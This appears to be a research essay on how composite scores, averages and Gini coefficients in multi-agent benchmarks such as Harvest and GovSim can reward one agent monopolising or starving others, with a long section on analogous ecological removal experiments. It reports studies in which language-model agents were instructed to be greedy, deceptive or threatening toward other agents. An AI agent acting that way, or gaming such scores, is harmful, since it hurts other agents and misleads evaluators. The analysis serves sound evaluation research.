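Leibo and colleagues calculated the secondary scores only for visitor scenarios, because resident scenarios contain too few bots for a good sample. The results therefore omit the cases in which the focal agents outnumber the bots and could most easily dominate them. Running more episodes would increase the sample size.

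A low background return also needs to be compared with a baseline, since some bots earn little even when no other agent harms them. One option is to rerun the scenario with additional bots replacing the focal agents and see whether the original bots earn more.

### What recent papers report

By 2023, peace was no longer a commonly used measure. The review by Du and colleagues found that papers on agents with partly conflicting interests agreed that collective return was important. It listed sustainability and equality, but not peace, as measures that several papers shared. Only some papers from 2025 and 2026 measure peace.

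Some researchers still use the peace score. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) adopts all four scores from 2017. Wu reports more peaceful and sustainable behaviour in Harvest when agents have reputations. Each agent forms opinions of the others it sees, averages them with the opinions of agents nearby, and receives rewards that depend partly on its own reputation. This is evidence that agents can keep the apples growing without excluding others. But a fixed rule determines which acts improve a reputation, so if the rule penalises use of the beam, some of the extra peace is behaviour that the agents were rewarded for.

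*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) uses sustainability as its main measure for a twelve-agent Harvest and reports peace in an appendix. It compares its method, DRIVE, with an older one, MATE, in which agents reward each other with tokens of fixed value. MATE's agents scored higher on peace than DRIVE's under three of four schedules for changing the rewards during training. Under two of those three, MATE's sustainability fell significantly compared with training on unchanged rewards so, as in 2017, a higher peace score did not mean that the agents were harvesting sustainably.

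Altmann and colleagues also measured payoffs in a two-agent version of Harvest, and these show why total reward cannot replace the peace score.

| Behaviour | Reward per step, agent A | Reward per step, agent B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both harvest with restraint | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| A stuns B and harvests freely | 0.90 | −0.01 | 0.89 |
| Both stun and harvest freely | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

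The total is almost 50% higher when one agent keeps the other stunned than when they share. The victim's −0.01 is the penalty that every agent receives at each step, so the victim collects almost nothing. This outcome would have the highest efficiency score. Its peace score would be close to 1 out of 2, and its equality score would be about 0.49, compared with 1 when the agents share. With only two agents, the equality formula gives 0.5 when one collects everything.

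Other papers mainly check total reward by measuring equality. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), a benchmark for current language models, plots average return against the Gini coefficient in two worlds, including a version of Harvest. In both, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest return and one of the most even distributions. This is good evidence that no single agent took everything, although no model fully resolved either dilemma. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) plots each agent's return alongside a fairness measure, so readers can see which agents lost out.

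Equality alone is a weak check, because agents can earn equally little after ruining a shared resource. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) found high equality in Harvest under every training method it compared. Under two of those methods, the group's total reward rose early in training and then fell to a much lower level. The equality scores did little to distinguish these two methods from the others.

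In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs to control ten agents, and gave some of the models the peace score as feedback between drafts. The main results table lists efficiency, equality and sustainability, but not peace. Gallego described peace to the models as the absence of aggressive firing, but the formula counts the agents still in play, so an agent that repeatedly fires and misses does not lower the score.

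Gallego's experiment includes a peaceful division of territory. In Gathering, a game where apples return on a fixed timer, models that received the social scores wrote a program that assigns each square to the nearest agent and never fires the beam. Models that saw only the average reward wrote one that combines fixed strips of land with rules for combat. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, equality was 0.97 under both kinds of feedback and efficiency was almost identical (4.59 and 4.58), so the social scores made no real difference to either measure.

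It is unclear how the peaceful division would hold up against an outsider. All ten agents run the same program, so none of them tests a boundary, and there is no separate background population whose returns Gallego could report. The program also divides the land only among agents in play, so if an intruder removed one, its neighbours would immediately absorb its territory. They would give the territory back if the intruder let the agent return. A visitor scenario with one aggressive bot would test how the division holds up, and could also serve as a reintroduction test if the removed agent came back while the bot was still there.

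## How can averages and composite scores reward an outcome in which one agent takes everything?

Melting Pot's main score averages over the agents under test, so it does not fall when two of them take everything, as long as the total does not fall. To turn a log into one number, an evaluator has to combine results across agents, points in time, kinds of harm and runs. Each time, a reasonable-looking way of combining them can improve the score while the worst-off agent loses.

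### Agents, moments and kinds of harm

Four agents share a lake that can supply 50 tons of fish a month without shrinking. If each catches 10 tons, the average catch is 10. If one agent keeps the others off the water and catches 45 tons itself, the average rises to 11.25, while the worst-off agent's catch falls from 10 to zero.

*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) guards against a version of this problem. Its main measure divides the agents' total utility by the highest possible total. This value can be high even when some neighbourhoods are nearly empty, so the paper adds a Gini coefficient for how residents are distributed across nine blocks. But that coefficient compares blocks, so one badly off agent in a well-filled block would not affect it.

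Averages over time don't show the order of events. An agent that needs seven tons of fish a month and cannot store any will survive four months if it catches seven tons every month. If it catches 16 tons in each of the first two months and nothing afterwards, its average rises to eight tons, but it starves in the third month.

A plain count of harmful acts gives each act the same weight, however serious it is. Suppose an agent punches its neighbours 20 times in one week. The next week it punches them five times and locks one neighbour out of that neighbour's own food store, and the neighbour starves. The count falls from 20 to 6.

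### Combining runs

Researchers usually repeat a simulation and combine the runs. They can pool the runs, dividing all attacks by all agent-days, or calculate a rate for each run and average the rates. The table compares the two methods for one peaceful run and one violent run, each starting with ten agents. In one version of the violent run, the victims live for the full 100 days. In the other, nine agents die at the end of day 10 and the run stops.

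| | Victims live for 100 days | Victims die after 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful run | 0 attacks in 1,000 agent-days | 0 attacks in 1,000 agent-days |
| Violent run | 500 attacks in 1,000 agent-days | 50 attacks in 100 agent-days |
| Pooled rate | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| Mean of the two runs' rates | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Killing the victims early cuts the pooled rate by more than 80%, because the violent run then contributes few agent-days. The mean of the runs' rates does not change, and neither measure includes the nine deaths. The mean is the better guide to what would happen in a new world, but it can be noisy because a one-day run counts as much as a 100-day run.

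Dropping failed runs can distort the score more. If six of ten runs have 0.1 attacks per agent-day and four have 0.5, the mean is 0.26. If a change to the agents' instructions then makes the four more violent runs fatal, and the evaluator discards them as incomplete, the mean improves to 0.10.

How an evaluation scores runs that stop early can decide the result, even if it discards nothing. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) put five agents on a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round and drops out for good if its catch and savings cannot cover that. In one condition, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 emptied a well-stocked lake in an average of 2.6 rounds. All five were still active when each run stopped, so the average number of agents active at the end was 5.0, the best possible. Rehm also reports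 the average number alive in round 12, which was 0 because runs that ended early count as zero.

### Harm that rises in every group and falls overall

A change in which agents are present can reverse a trend. In the hypothetical world below, ten weak and ten strong agents are potential targets in the first week, and eight of the weak agents are dead by the second week.

| | Weak agents | Strong agents | All agents |
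|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: number of targets | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Week 1: attacks per target per day | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| Week 2: number of targets | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Week 2: attacks per target per day | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Attacks per target rise by 20% in both groups from the first week to the second, yet the overall rate falls by 45%. The overall rate is an average of the two groups' rates, weighted by group size. Weak agents, which have the higher rate, shrink from half the population to a sixth, so their rate gets much less weight in the second week.

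This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which dividing a population into groups makes an association appear, vanish or reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) describes early Covid-19 data in which the fatality rate among cases was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group.

A reversal cannot occur if the groups have the same shares in both periods. An evaluator can therefore remove it by applying the first week's shares to the second week's rates. Here that gives 0.33 attacks per target per day, up from 0.275. The evaluator should define the groups before seeing the results, using something fixed at the start, such as initial strength, because someone who tries enough ways to divide a population can usually find a surprising pattern.

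The encyclopedia cites simulations suggesting that reversals occur in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. That is not very reassuring for a world where agents can die, because attacks by other agents shrink the weak group, and so the harm itself causes the change in weights that the paradox requires.

### GovSim's measures

Rehm's lake is a variant of GovSim, a widely used test of whether language-model agents can manage a shared resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim with three scenarios (fishing, grazing and pollution) that share the same mathematics. In the fishing scenario, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, learn what the others took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to that limit. If fewer than five tons are left, the lake collapses. A full run lasts 12 months.

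The table gives the measures for a constructed case in which one of four agents catches about 45 tons a month and the others catch nothing.

| Measure | Definition | One agent takes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Survival time | Months for which the resource stays above the collapse level | 12 of 12 |
| Survival rate | Share of runs in which it lasts all 12 months | 1 |
| Gain | Amount an agent collects over the run, averaged over agents | 135 of a possible 150 tons (0.9) |
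| Inequality | Gini coefficient of the agents' total gains | 0.75 |
| Over-usage | Share of individual catches above the sustainable limit | 0.05 |

Both survival measures track whether the lake's fish stock lasts. In the original GovSim, an agent that catches nothing does not die, so three agents can go a year without fish while the survival scores remain perfect.

The over-usage formula compares each agent's catch separately with the amount the whole group can take without shrinking the stock, which is half the fish in the lake. An agent that takes 45 tons from a full lake is therefore under the limit of 50. Five agents could also destroy the lake with no over-usage. If each takes 15 tons from a full lake in the first month, 25 tons remain and double to 50. If each then takes 10, the lake is empty, although no catch exceeded the limit. Rehm found that individual over-usage never rose above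 1.08% and replaced it with overshoot, the share of rounds in which the group's total catch was too high.

Piatti and colleagues follow Perolat and colleagues in reporting their measures separately. Later papers have combined them anyway.

### The system health score

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, average the five measures into a score they call system health:

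H = 100 × [m + q + g + (1 − e) + (1 − o)] / 5

Here m is survival time, q survival rate, g gain, e inequality and o over-usage, each divided by its maximum. If the maximum for inequality and over-usage is 1, the constructed case scores

100 × (1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.25 + 0.95) / 5 = 82.

A group that shares everything equally can score lower. It scores 81 if its lake survives the full year in only 60% of runs and lasts 10 months on average across all runs, with a gain of 0.7 and over-usage of 0.1.

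The constructed case is as unequal as a group of four can be, because 0.75 is the highest possible Gini coefficient for four agents. The formula still gives the group a quarter of the credit for equality. Dividing the coefficient by 0.75 would remove that credit, but the score would only fall to 77. Equality makes up one fifth of the total, so inequality can lower the score by at most 20 points.

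Other weights can make the penalty smaller. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) combines the same five measures but gives survival time, survival rate and over-usage a quarter each, and gain and equality an eighth each. The constructed case scores 88 on this scale. The weights are meant to measure sustainability, and the lake in this case is sustainable, so the score is misleading only if read as a measure of how the agents treat one another.

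The scores that Kulshreshtha and colleagues published use a harsher scale. They can be reproduced only by dividing each measure by the model's value in cooperative groups or its value in groups with an uncooperative agent, whichever is larger. On this scale, the constructed case would score 58 when compared with a perfect cooperative group, because it would get no credit for equality or over-usage.

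This scale has a different flaw because its scores are relative to each model's own performance. Cooperative Mistral-7B groups destroyed the resource after one round on average and never lasted the full 12 rounds, yet they score 64. GPT-5-mini groups with an uncooperative agent score 23.2, while cooperative groups using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model score 79.7, even though both had a 20% survival rate and the GPT-5-mini groups had higher gain and lower over-usage.

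### What uncooperative agents did

The constructed case is not a result from *The Subtle Art of Defection*, in which Kulshreshtha and colleagues instructed one agent to be uncooperative in one of six ways, such as greed, deception or threats. When all agents cooperated, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini groups sustained the resource for all 12 rounds in every run, but the other four models often failed to. With one uncooperative agent, the average survival time was between 1 and 6 rounds, depending on the model, system health was between 13.8 and 40, and the Gini coefficient was at most 0.33.

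The score fell when one agent behaved badly, mainly because the resource collapsed. Piatti and colleagues found a similar result when they added a newcomer with selfish instructions to four GPT-4o agents that had already spent three months together. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, the average gain almost halved, and every other measure worsened.

These experiments are poor evidence about a patient monopolist because the greedy agents in *The Subtle Art of Defection* were instructed, among other things, to deplete the resource as quickly as possible. The agents that made threats are closer to the constructed case, since they announced that they would take 25 units every month and destroy everything if anyone opposed them. In the fishing scenario, system health was 20 under threats, compared with 100 under cooperation.

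If the other three agents had given in to the threat and divided the remaining 25 sustainable units among themselves, the lake would have lasted. The Gini coefficient would have been 0.25, and the score would have been 95 with fixed maxima or about 80 on the published scale. Giving in would have raised the score by at least 60 points.

### Equal scores for very different groups

Some groups in Rehm's results had matching scores even though their members' fates differed from group to group. In most of these runs, agents could propose laws as short computer programs and vote on them, including laws that removed members. In the harshest setting, the lake's sustainable yield fell to 28 units per round, while five agents needed 35.

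The main outcome, "intact-community survival", requires a group to last 12 rounds without anyone starving, but members whom the group removes do not count as starved. Rehm found that letting the agents reason at length before proposing and voting raised this outcome from 2.5% to 27.5% (11 of 40 runs), and so did giving the group a treasury of 100 units at the start. Groups removed members in all 11 successes with extra reasoning, but kept all five members in ten of the 11 successes with a treasury. Among runs that reached round 12, including some with starvation, an average of about 2.2 agents remained with extra reasoning and 4.3 with a treasury.

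Without either change, one run out of 40 succeeded. In that run, an agent proposed a law removing four of the five members, including itself, and three of those four voted for it. The group counted as intact with one agent left. This was hardly domination, since the agent that proposed the law gave up its own place, and there was too little fish for everyone, so only a smaller group may have been able to last. Rehm says that the measure does not mean all members remain, and tracks removals separately. But the success rate alone does not show whether five agents remained or only one.

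In another comparison, groups of five agents running on either GPT-5.4 Mini or Mistral Large 3 had plenty of fish and no power to make laws. Both sets of groups lasted all 12 rounds in every run and never overfished. All five GPT agents survived, compared with an average of 1.6 Mistral agents; the rest starved. Yet the system health formula with fixed maxima, using Rehm's efficiency figure for gain and overshoot for over-usage, scores the Mistral groups only six points lower, at 88 compared with 94.

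The Mistral agents probably starved because the group was too cautious. They caught an average of about 29 units per round, too little to feed five agents, although the lake could supply 50. Rehm's main outcome does separate the two models because it counts any starvation as failure. GPT-5.4 Mini scores 100% and Mistral Large 3 scores zero.

### What the Gini coefficient leaves out

The Gini coefficient rises when one agent takes everything. But it depends only on the amounts agents hold, so swapping the holdings of a thief and its victim would leave it unchanged.

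Different distributions can also produce the same Gini coefficient. It is 0.25 when four agents hold 3, 1, 1 and 1 units of food, and also when they hold 2, 2, 2 and 0. In the first group, one agent is rich but everyone eats. In the second, three agents may have joined forces to shut out the fourth.

The coefficient for a single month cannot show whether the same agent takes the most every month. If one of four agents takes the whole catch each month, every monthly coefficient is 0.75, whether the agents take turns or the same one always wins. A coefficient calculated from totals for the year is 0 if they take turns and 0.75 if the same agent always wins. GovSim uses totals, but a coefficient based on totals rises slowly after a takeover. If four agents share equally for nine months and one then takes everything for the last three, the coefficient for the year is only 0.19.

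It is harder still to tell whether the leading agent could lose its position. An agent might have most of the fish because it controls the only boat, or because it works longest, in which case a neighbour could overtake it by working more. Changes in rank from month to month would be some evidence that others can overtake the leader, but a stable ranking is consistent with both explanations.

Agents can earn equal incomes while doing unequal amounts of work. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* therefore separately measures how evenly agents share the labour that produces a public good. This measure is zero when one agent does all the work and the rest benefit without working.

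As in Harvest, equality can stay high after agents ruin the resource. In Piatti and colleagues' tests, Claude-3 Haiku agents destroyed the resource in the first month of every run and scored 91.0 out of 100 for equality. Claude-3 Opus agents kept it for the full year in 46.7% of runs and scored 91.4. A measure of income also does not measure power, as Borah's kings showed.

### The case for a single score

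In a 2008 handbook on composite indicators, the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre point out that people find one score easier to interpret than a long list and that it helps them follow progress over time. They also describe the main objection, that the choice of weights is arbitrary, and warn that a composite can hide serious failings in some dimensions if it is not built transparently.

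A score fixed in advance also gives researchers fewer chances to pick a flattering result. With ten measures, a developer can usually find one on which its model improved. Extra measures can mislead honest researchers too, because making more comparisons raises the odds of finding a difference by chance. In Rehm's study, intact survival on the well-stocked lake was 52.5% when agents couldn't make laws and 75% when they could. Taken alone, that difference has a p-value of 0.035, meaning that a gap at least this large would be fairly unlikely if the laws had no effect. After correction for six related tests, the p-value is 0.211, which is weak evidence.

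Both arguments support choosing the measures before the experiment, but neither requires using only one. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of risk management for AI agents, recommends publishing the parts alongside any composite. Putting two numbers before the composite would make most domination visible: how many of the original agents are still alive, and how much the worst-off agent received. For the constructed lake, the report would read "four of four alive, lowest gain zero, system health 82". The evaluator can get both numbers from existing logs, and anyone who needs a ranking can still use the composite.

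A less attractive solution is to combine the parts with a geometric mean, which multiplies the five parts and takes the fifth root. A very low part lowers this mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. The constructed case would score 73, or zero if inequality is divided by its true maximum of 0.75. But a survival rate of zero also makes the whole score zero. Four of the six models in *The Subtle Art of Defection* had a survival rate of zero with an uncooperative agent, so all four would score zero and could not be ranked against each other.

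The worst-off agent's result needs a precise definition. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) reports six dimensions, including "weakest welfare" and the welfare of the central player, such as a bank. These are more informative than an average alone. However, "weakest welfare" is the lowest average welfare among three environments, so it could fail to show that one agent lost everything.

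The order of calculation matters for the same reason. If each of four agents monopolises the lake in one of four runs, averaging each agent's catch over the runs gives all of them 11.25 tons a month. The lowest average is 11.25 and the Gini coefficient is zero, even though each run left three of the four agents with nothing. Taking the lowest catch in each run and then averaging across runs gives zero.

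A low minimum needs to be compared with a baseline, such as what the worst-off agent catches when it has the lake to itself. The same is true of the returns of Melting Pot's bots.

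## How do ecologists read a community in which competition has already removed the losers?

An evaluator has to remove a badly off agent's neighbours to find out what it would catch without them. Ecologists have run similar removal experiments on plants and animals for decades, partly because observation alone can mislead them. Where one species has already driven out its rivals, an observer sees no competition between species.

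### Competitive exclusion

Ecologists usually start with the Lotka–Volterra competition model. N₁ and N₂ are the population sizes of two species, r is a species' growth rate when it is uncrowded, and K is the population size it would reach alone. The coefficient α₁₂ is the effect of one member of species 2 on species 1, relative to the effect of one more member of species 1. α₂₁ is the same measure for the effect of species 1 on species 2.

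growth of species 1 = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁)

growth of species 2 = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂)

In this example, both species have r = 0.5 per season and K = 100, with α₁₂ = 0.5 and α₂₁ = 1.5, so species 1 does more damage than it receives. The table below starts with 20 of each and updates the numbers once a season. The last column shows how many more individuals the two species together would have added in the next season if neither had affected the other.

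| Season | Species 1 | Species 2 | Growth lost to the other species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 61 | 30 | 18.6 |
| 10 | 87 | 12 | 10.7 |
| 15 | 97 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 99 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Measured competition peaks around season 5 and then fades to nothing, although the coefficients never change. By season 20, total competition is a fifth of what it was at the start, but each remaining member of species 2 faces five times as much pressure from species 1 as it did then. A biologist who arrives in season 30 will find about 100 members of species 1 and no sign of competition.

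Simha (2022) traces the competitive exclusion principle to the 1930s, when the biologist Georgy Gause set species of yeast and of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, to compete in the laboratory. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (Johnson and Hastings, 2022) states the principle as a limit in which at most L species can coexist by dividing up L resources. Dozens of plankton species can live in one lake on a handful of nutrients, which seems to break this rule. Ecologists have since found several explanations, including fluctuating conditions that favour different species at different times. Competitive exclusion may therefore explain why a site has only one species, but ecologists cannot assume it does just because the missing species would have competed with the one that is there.

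### The ghost of competition past

Competition can also leave both species in place but living apart. If two similar species use different parts of a shore, their ancestors may have competed for all of it until each evolved to specialise. Connell (1980), in *Diversity and the coevolution of competitors, or the ghost of competition past*, called this explanation "the ghost of competition past" and argued that ecologists accepted it too easily. When he told colleagues that competition seemed to have little effect on where some species lived, they often replied that he could not find any because evolution had already eliminated it. By that reasoning, both the presence and the absence of competition today support the theory, so observation cannot refute it. Connell wrote that he would no longer accept the reply without strong evidence from field experiments.

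Connell's rival explanation was that the species might have evolved in different places and settled in different parts of the shore when they met, because each was already suited to its own part. He thought this was more likely in diverse communities, where any two species meet too rarely to shape each other's evolution. In a Queensland rainforest, he and his colleagues looked at the nearest neighbours of 119 trees of the most common species and found 57 other species among them.

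Connell proposed a test that uses newcomers. Suppose species X occupies a narrow range of habitats where its presumed competitor Y lives and a wide range where Y is absent. The ecologist moves some X from the Y-free area into Y's area and removes Y from some of the plots there. If the newcomers keep to a narrow range only in plots where Y remains, competition is operating now. The ecologist also removes Y from around the local X. If the locals do not spread as widely as the newcomers did without Y, they have probably changed genetically. Connell would check this by moving some locals to the Y-free area.

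Mussels show why the newcomers matter. *Mytilus edulis* lives on both sheltered and wave-beaten shores in the Atlantic, but mostly on sheltered ones in the north Pacific, where it meets *Mytilus californianus*. When J. R. E. Harger removed *californianus* from wave-beaten rock, the local *edulis* still could not take over, because the surf tore them off as they grew. Competition may still explain their absence, though this result alone suggests otherwise. Harger also found that *californianus* grows around any *edulis* that survive on such shores and crushes them, and that Atlantic and Pacific *edulis* keep different shell shapes even when they grow up together. Pacific *edulis* may have lost the ability to live in heavy surf. Harger moved Atlantic mussels to the Pacific but did not test whether they could spread onto wave-beaten rock once *californianus* was gone, so the question was still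 open when Connell wrote.

When removing one species has no effect on another, the two may never have competed, or the losing species may no longer be able to use what it lost. Similarly, an agent that has learned to stay away from a field might keep avoiding it after its competitor is removed. A fresh copy of that agent, which has not learned to avoid the field, could serve as the newcomer.

Records of the species that lost would help too. *The Ghost of Competition Present* (Miller, terHorst and Burns, 2009) suggests that the traits of unsuccessful species may help explain which species succeed. Field ecologists often have no such records, but a simulation can log every agent that was ever in it.

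### Losses before the count and after it

Past losses can make a community look resilient. Balmford (1996), in *Extinction filters and current resilience*, argued that communities appear far more resilient to a threat if they have faced something similar before. The New York Times (2019) gives his example of island birds, many of which cannot protect their eggs from rats that arrived on ships. Birds may cope better with new rats on islands that have had native rodents for thousands of years, partly because the species that couldn't cope would have died out long ago. An ecologist who studied only those islands might conclude that rats do birds little harm.

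Betts, Wolf and colleagues tested the idea worldwide in *Extinction filters mediate the global effects of habitat fragmentation on animals* (2019), using 73 datasets covering 4,489 species. Breaking up a forest creates more edge, so the researchers classified forest species by whether they avoid edges. In regions with little history of severe fires, glaciation, tropical storms or forest clearance, 51.3% of forest species avoided edges, compared with 18.1% in regions with a history of such disturbance.

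As Betts and colleagues point out, the sensitive species may have died out in the disturbed regions, adapted, or never colonised them. We can't tell from the data which of these happened. But if both kinds of region started with the same mix of species and the whole difference came from extinction, a region with 100 forest species would have lost about 40, all edge-avoiders, and would now look nearly three times less vulnerable. The difference between regions generally persisted after the researchers adjusted for latitude, though they were comparing places, not running an experiment.

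A community may also carry an extinction debt, meaning species that are still present but will die out because of something that has already happened. Imagine a species that occupies 20% of the patches in a landscape and dies out in 2% of its patches each year. Each occupied patch sends out 0.025 new colonies a year, but a fifth of them land on patches the species already holds, so gains and losses balance. Then loggers destroy a quarter of all patches at random, and a quarter of the colonies fail because they land on destroyed patches. Even when nearly all the surviving patches are empty, each occupied patch now founds only about 0.019 colonies a year, less than the loss of 0.02. The species will disappear, but a century later it still holds about 10% of the original patches, so a species count still includes it. A count of agents would likewise include the agent outside the locked room,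 which has only a few days of power left.

*Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* (1994), which introduced the term "extinction debt", predicts that habitat destruction drives the best competitor extinct first, followed by the others in order of competitive ability. In models of this type, the best competitors are the slowest to colonise new patches, so the species that remain need not be the ones that outcompeted the others.

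Extinction debts are hard to verify. Figueiredo (2019) notes that conservation can still prevent delayed extinctions, so a debt may have been real even if the extinctions never happen. The forecast may also have been wrong. Ecologists often predict extinctions from a curve relating the number of species to the size of an area, and the predictions almost always exceed the extinctions they observe. Ecologists came to explain the gap as extinction debt, but the title of a later paper, *Species-area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (2011), attributes it to the method. The claim that the missing extinctions are still to come is as hard to refute as the claim that competition is absent because it has already ended. In the patch example, though, the forecast depends on rates of gain and loss that an ecologist could measure today.

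### Taking a competitor out

The Portal Project in the Arizona desert has used removals to study competition among seed-eating rodents since 1977. It has 24 fenced plots, each 50 metres square. Some plots have large gates that admit every species, others have small gates that keep out the dominant competitors, kangaroo rats, and the rest have no gates. Researchers trap each plot monthly and remove any animals that the plot is meant to exclude.

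Christensen, Simpson and Ernest (2019), in *Established rodent community delays recovery of dominant competitor following experimental disturbance*, report rodent counts from before and after March 2015, when the project opened some of the closed plots to all rodents. Before the change, plots without the dominant kangaroo rats averaged 7.8 smaller seed-eaters per month, 37% more than the 5.7 on open plots. This difference is evidence of present competition that does not depend on observing fights.

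After the gates opened, the smaller rodents fell back to normal numbers within a few months. Kangaroo rats reached normal numbers in about three months on plots that had been closed to all rodents, but took about two years to do so on plots where other rodents were already living. A one-year study of the occupied plots would have found that kangaroo rats, the dominant competitor, had failed to recover. Christensen and colleagues doubt that the resident rodents drove the kangaroo rats off, since the residents' numbers dropped so quickly. Differences in vegetation were slight, and the cause of the delay is still unclear.

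Other removal experiments have had similar results. *Niche partitioning in an assemblage of granivorous rodents* describes an experiment in shortgrass prairie in which deer mice became more numerous after researchers removed a species of vole, although the two species overlapped little in the resources they used. The ghost of competition past would also produce little overlap, but these species were still competing. The response to a removal can also change over time. At Portal, according to the title of *Maintenance of community function through compensation breaks down over time*, other rodents did not compensate for the missing kangaroo rats indefinitely.

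Removing a dominant species can increase competition among the rest. *Exclusion of invasive predators triggers succession, competition and habitat diversification* compares small mammals inside and outside a fence in arid Australia. Invasive predators outside the fence kept numbers so low that the small mammals rarely competed, while competition became dominant inside, where there were no such predators. Scoring the two areas by how little their small mammals competed would therefore have favored the one with the predators. Fencing out the predators did not undo the earlier losses, because more than 60% of the local mammal species had already died out locally or globally and many could not return.

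### Growth from rarity

Johnson and Hastings warn that finding two species in the same place does not show that they coexist. One may be dying out, or may persist only because migrants keep arriving. The stricter invasion criterion requires that each species, when rare, would increase among the others once those have settled into their long-run numbers. A species that meets this criterion can recover from a bad year.

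In the Lotka–Volterra equations, a rare species 2 faces K₁ members of species 1 and almost none of its own kind. Its growth rate per individual is

r₂ × (1 − α₂₁K₁/K₂)

which is positive when α₂₁K₁ is less than K₂. The condition for species 1 is the same with the numbers swapped. The table applies both conditions to the excluding pair from before, and to a pair that differs only in having α₂₁ = 0.8.

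| | Excluding pair | Coexisting pair |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of species 1 when rare | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Growth rate of species 2 when rare | −0.25 | +0.10 |
| Long-run numbers | 100 and 0 | 83 and 33 |
| Growth lost to the other species, per season | 0 | 18 |

The coexisting pair loses 18 potential individuals to competition every season for as long as it lasts, close to the number the excluding pair loses in its worst season. A score based on the amount of competition would therefore rank the pair in which one species died out as the better community. Ecologists can correctly tell the two pairs apart by measuring each species' growth rate when it is rare, and they can do this even after one species has died out by reintroducing some individuals.

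If both coefficients were 1.5, neither species could invade the other, and if the two were otherwise equal, the one that started with more members would win. A failed invasion would then show only which species was there first.

Kangaroo rats returned to Portal plots where they had been absent, but their return is not a clean test of growth from rarity because they are abundant in the surrounding desert. Many of the animals in the recovering plots had walked in from outside.

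### Where the criterion fails

In two-species models where crowding always slows growth, the species can coexist if each passes the test against the other. Johnson and Hastings conclude that in other models, passing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for coexistence.

Testing whether a species can invade when rare can wrongly rule out a species that would persist. Some animals do badly in small groups because they cannot find mates or defend themselves, which ecologists call an Allee effect. If a herd needs 20 members to hold off predators, five reintroduced animals will die out, but 40 might thrive. *Backward bifurcations in spatial replicator models* (2026) finds a related effect in a mathematical model of species spread over space, where a species that cannot invade when rare may persist if it starts above a threshold number or in a favourable arrangement.

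Chance also matters when only a few individuals return. If each has a birth rate of 0.3 and a death rate of 0.2, the population tends to grow, but a single founder's line dies out two times in three. With ten founders, the risk that all their lines die out is under 2%.

The opposite error is to conclude that a species can persist when it will later disappear. A newcomer's early growth may push the residents into a different stable state, in which they exclude it. Ecologists call this "the resident strikes back", and an experiment that stops at the first sign of growth will miss it.

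With more than two species, the residents may not all survive while the test is running. Suppose rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock. If an ecologist removes rock, scissors eliminate paper. When rock returns, it spreads easily and so passes the test, but it also eliminates scissors and becomes the only species left.

Whether all three could have lasted together depends on how fast they grow and decline. Near a community consisting only of rock, paper increases and scissors decrease. If the three species are symmetrical and the rates are +0.3 and −0.2, the sum is positive and all three persist. If the rates are +0.2 and −0.3, the signs are the same, but each species in turn almost completely dominates the community, and each swing brings the losers closer to extinction. This test of the sum is a special case of Josef Hofbauer's condition, which requires a set of positive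 weights that makes the weighted sum of growth rates positive in every community with a species missing.

In *Permanence via invasion graphs*, Hofbauer and Schreiber (2022) work out when the signs of invasion growth rates are enough to show that all the species persist. They list every smaller community that could exist and draw an arrow from one to another if an invasion could turn the first into the second. If no path of arrows returns to its starting point, then under some technical assumptions all the species persist, provided that each smaller community can be invaded by at least one species it lacks. Three species that beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors fail the first requirement because their arrows form a cycle. In a world with many kinds of agent, bringing back one lost agent therefore tests only one of the arrows.

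### An artificial ecology

Simulated agents make some of these measurements much easier. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025) uses grid worlds that hold more than 60,000 agents at the largest scale. A small neural network chooses each agent's actions. Agents must gather water, energy and biomass to survive, and can attack others and eat what they leave behind. They receive no rewards and do not learn during their lives. Their behaviour changes only because offspring inherit slightly altered networks, and networks that lead to more offspring become more common.

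In one experiment, Bejjani and colleagues varied the strength of attacks. An attack removed 10, 5 or 2.5 health points, with four runs at each setting. Agents have at most 10 points, so the strongest attack kills outright. Cutting the damage from 10 to 5 considerably reduced both attacks per agent and killings per attack. Populations grew larger, and the agents moved and ate more often. Cutting the damage to 2.5 made little further difference. Bejjani and colleagues explain that a weaker attack benefits the attacker less, so evolution favours it less and agents spend their time foraging instead.

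Here a low attack rate went with more living agents, the opposite of what happens when a winner has killed its rivals. But the agents attacked less after attacking became less effective, so the low rate is not evidence of restraint. The large population also doesn't show that different lineages coexisted, because the descendants of a single ancestor could have filled the world.

Another comparison, between sighted and blind populations in ocean worlds of 512 by 512 cells, depends heavily on the choice of measure. The killing rates below are approximate because they come from multiplying attacks by killings per attack.

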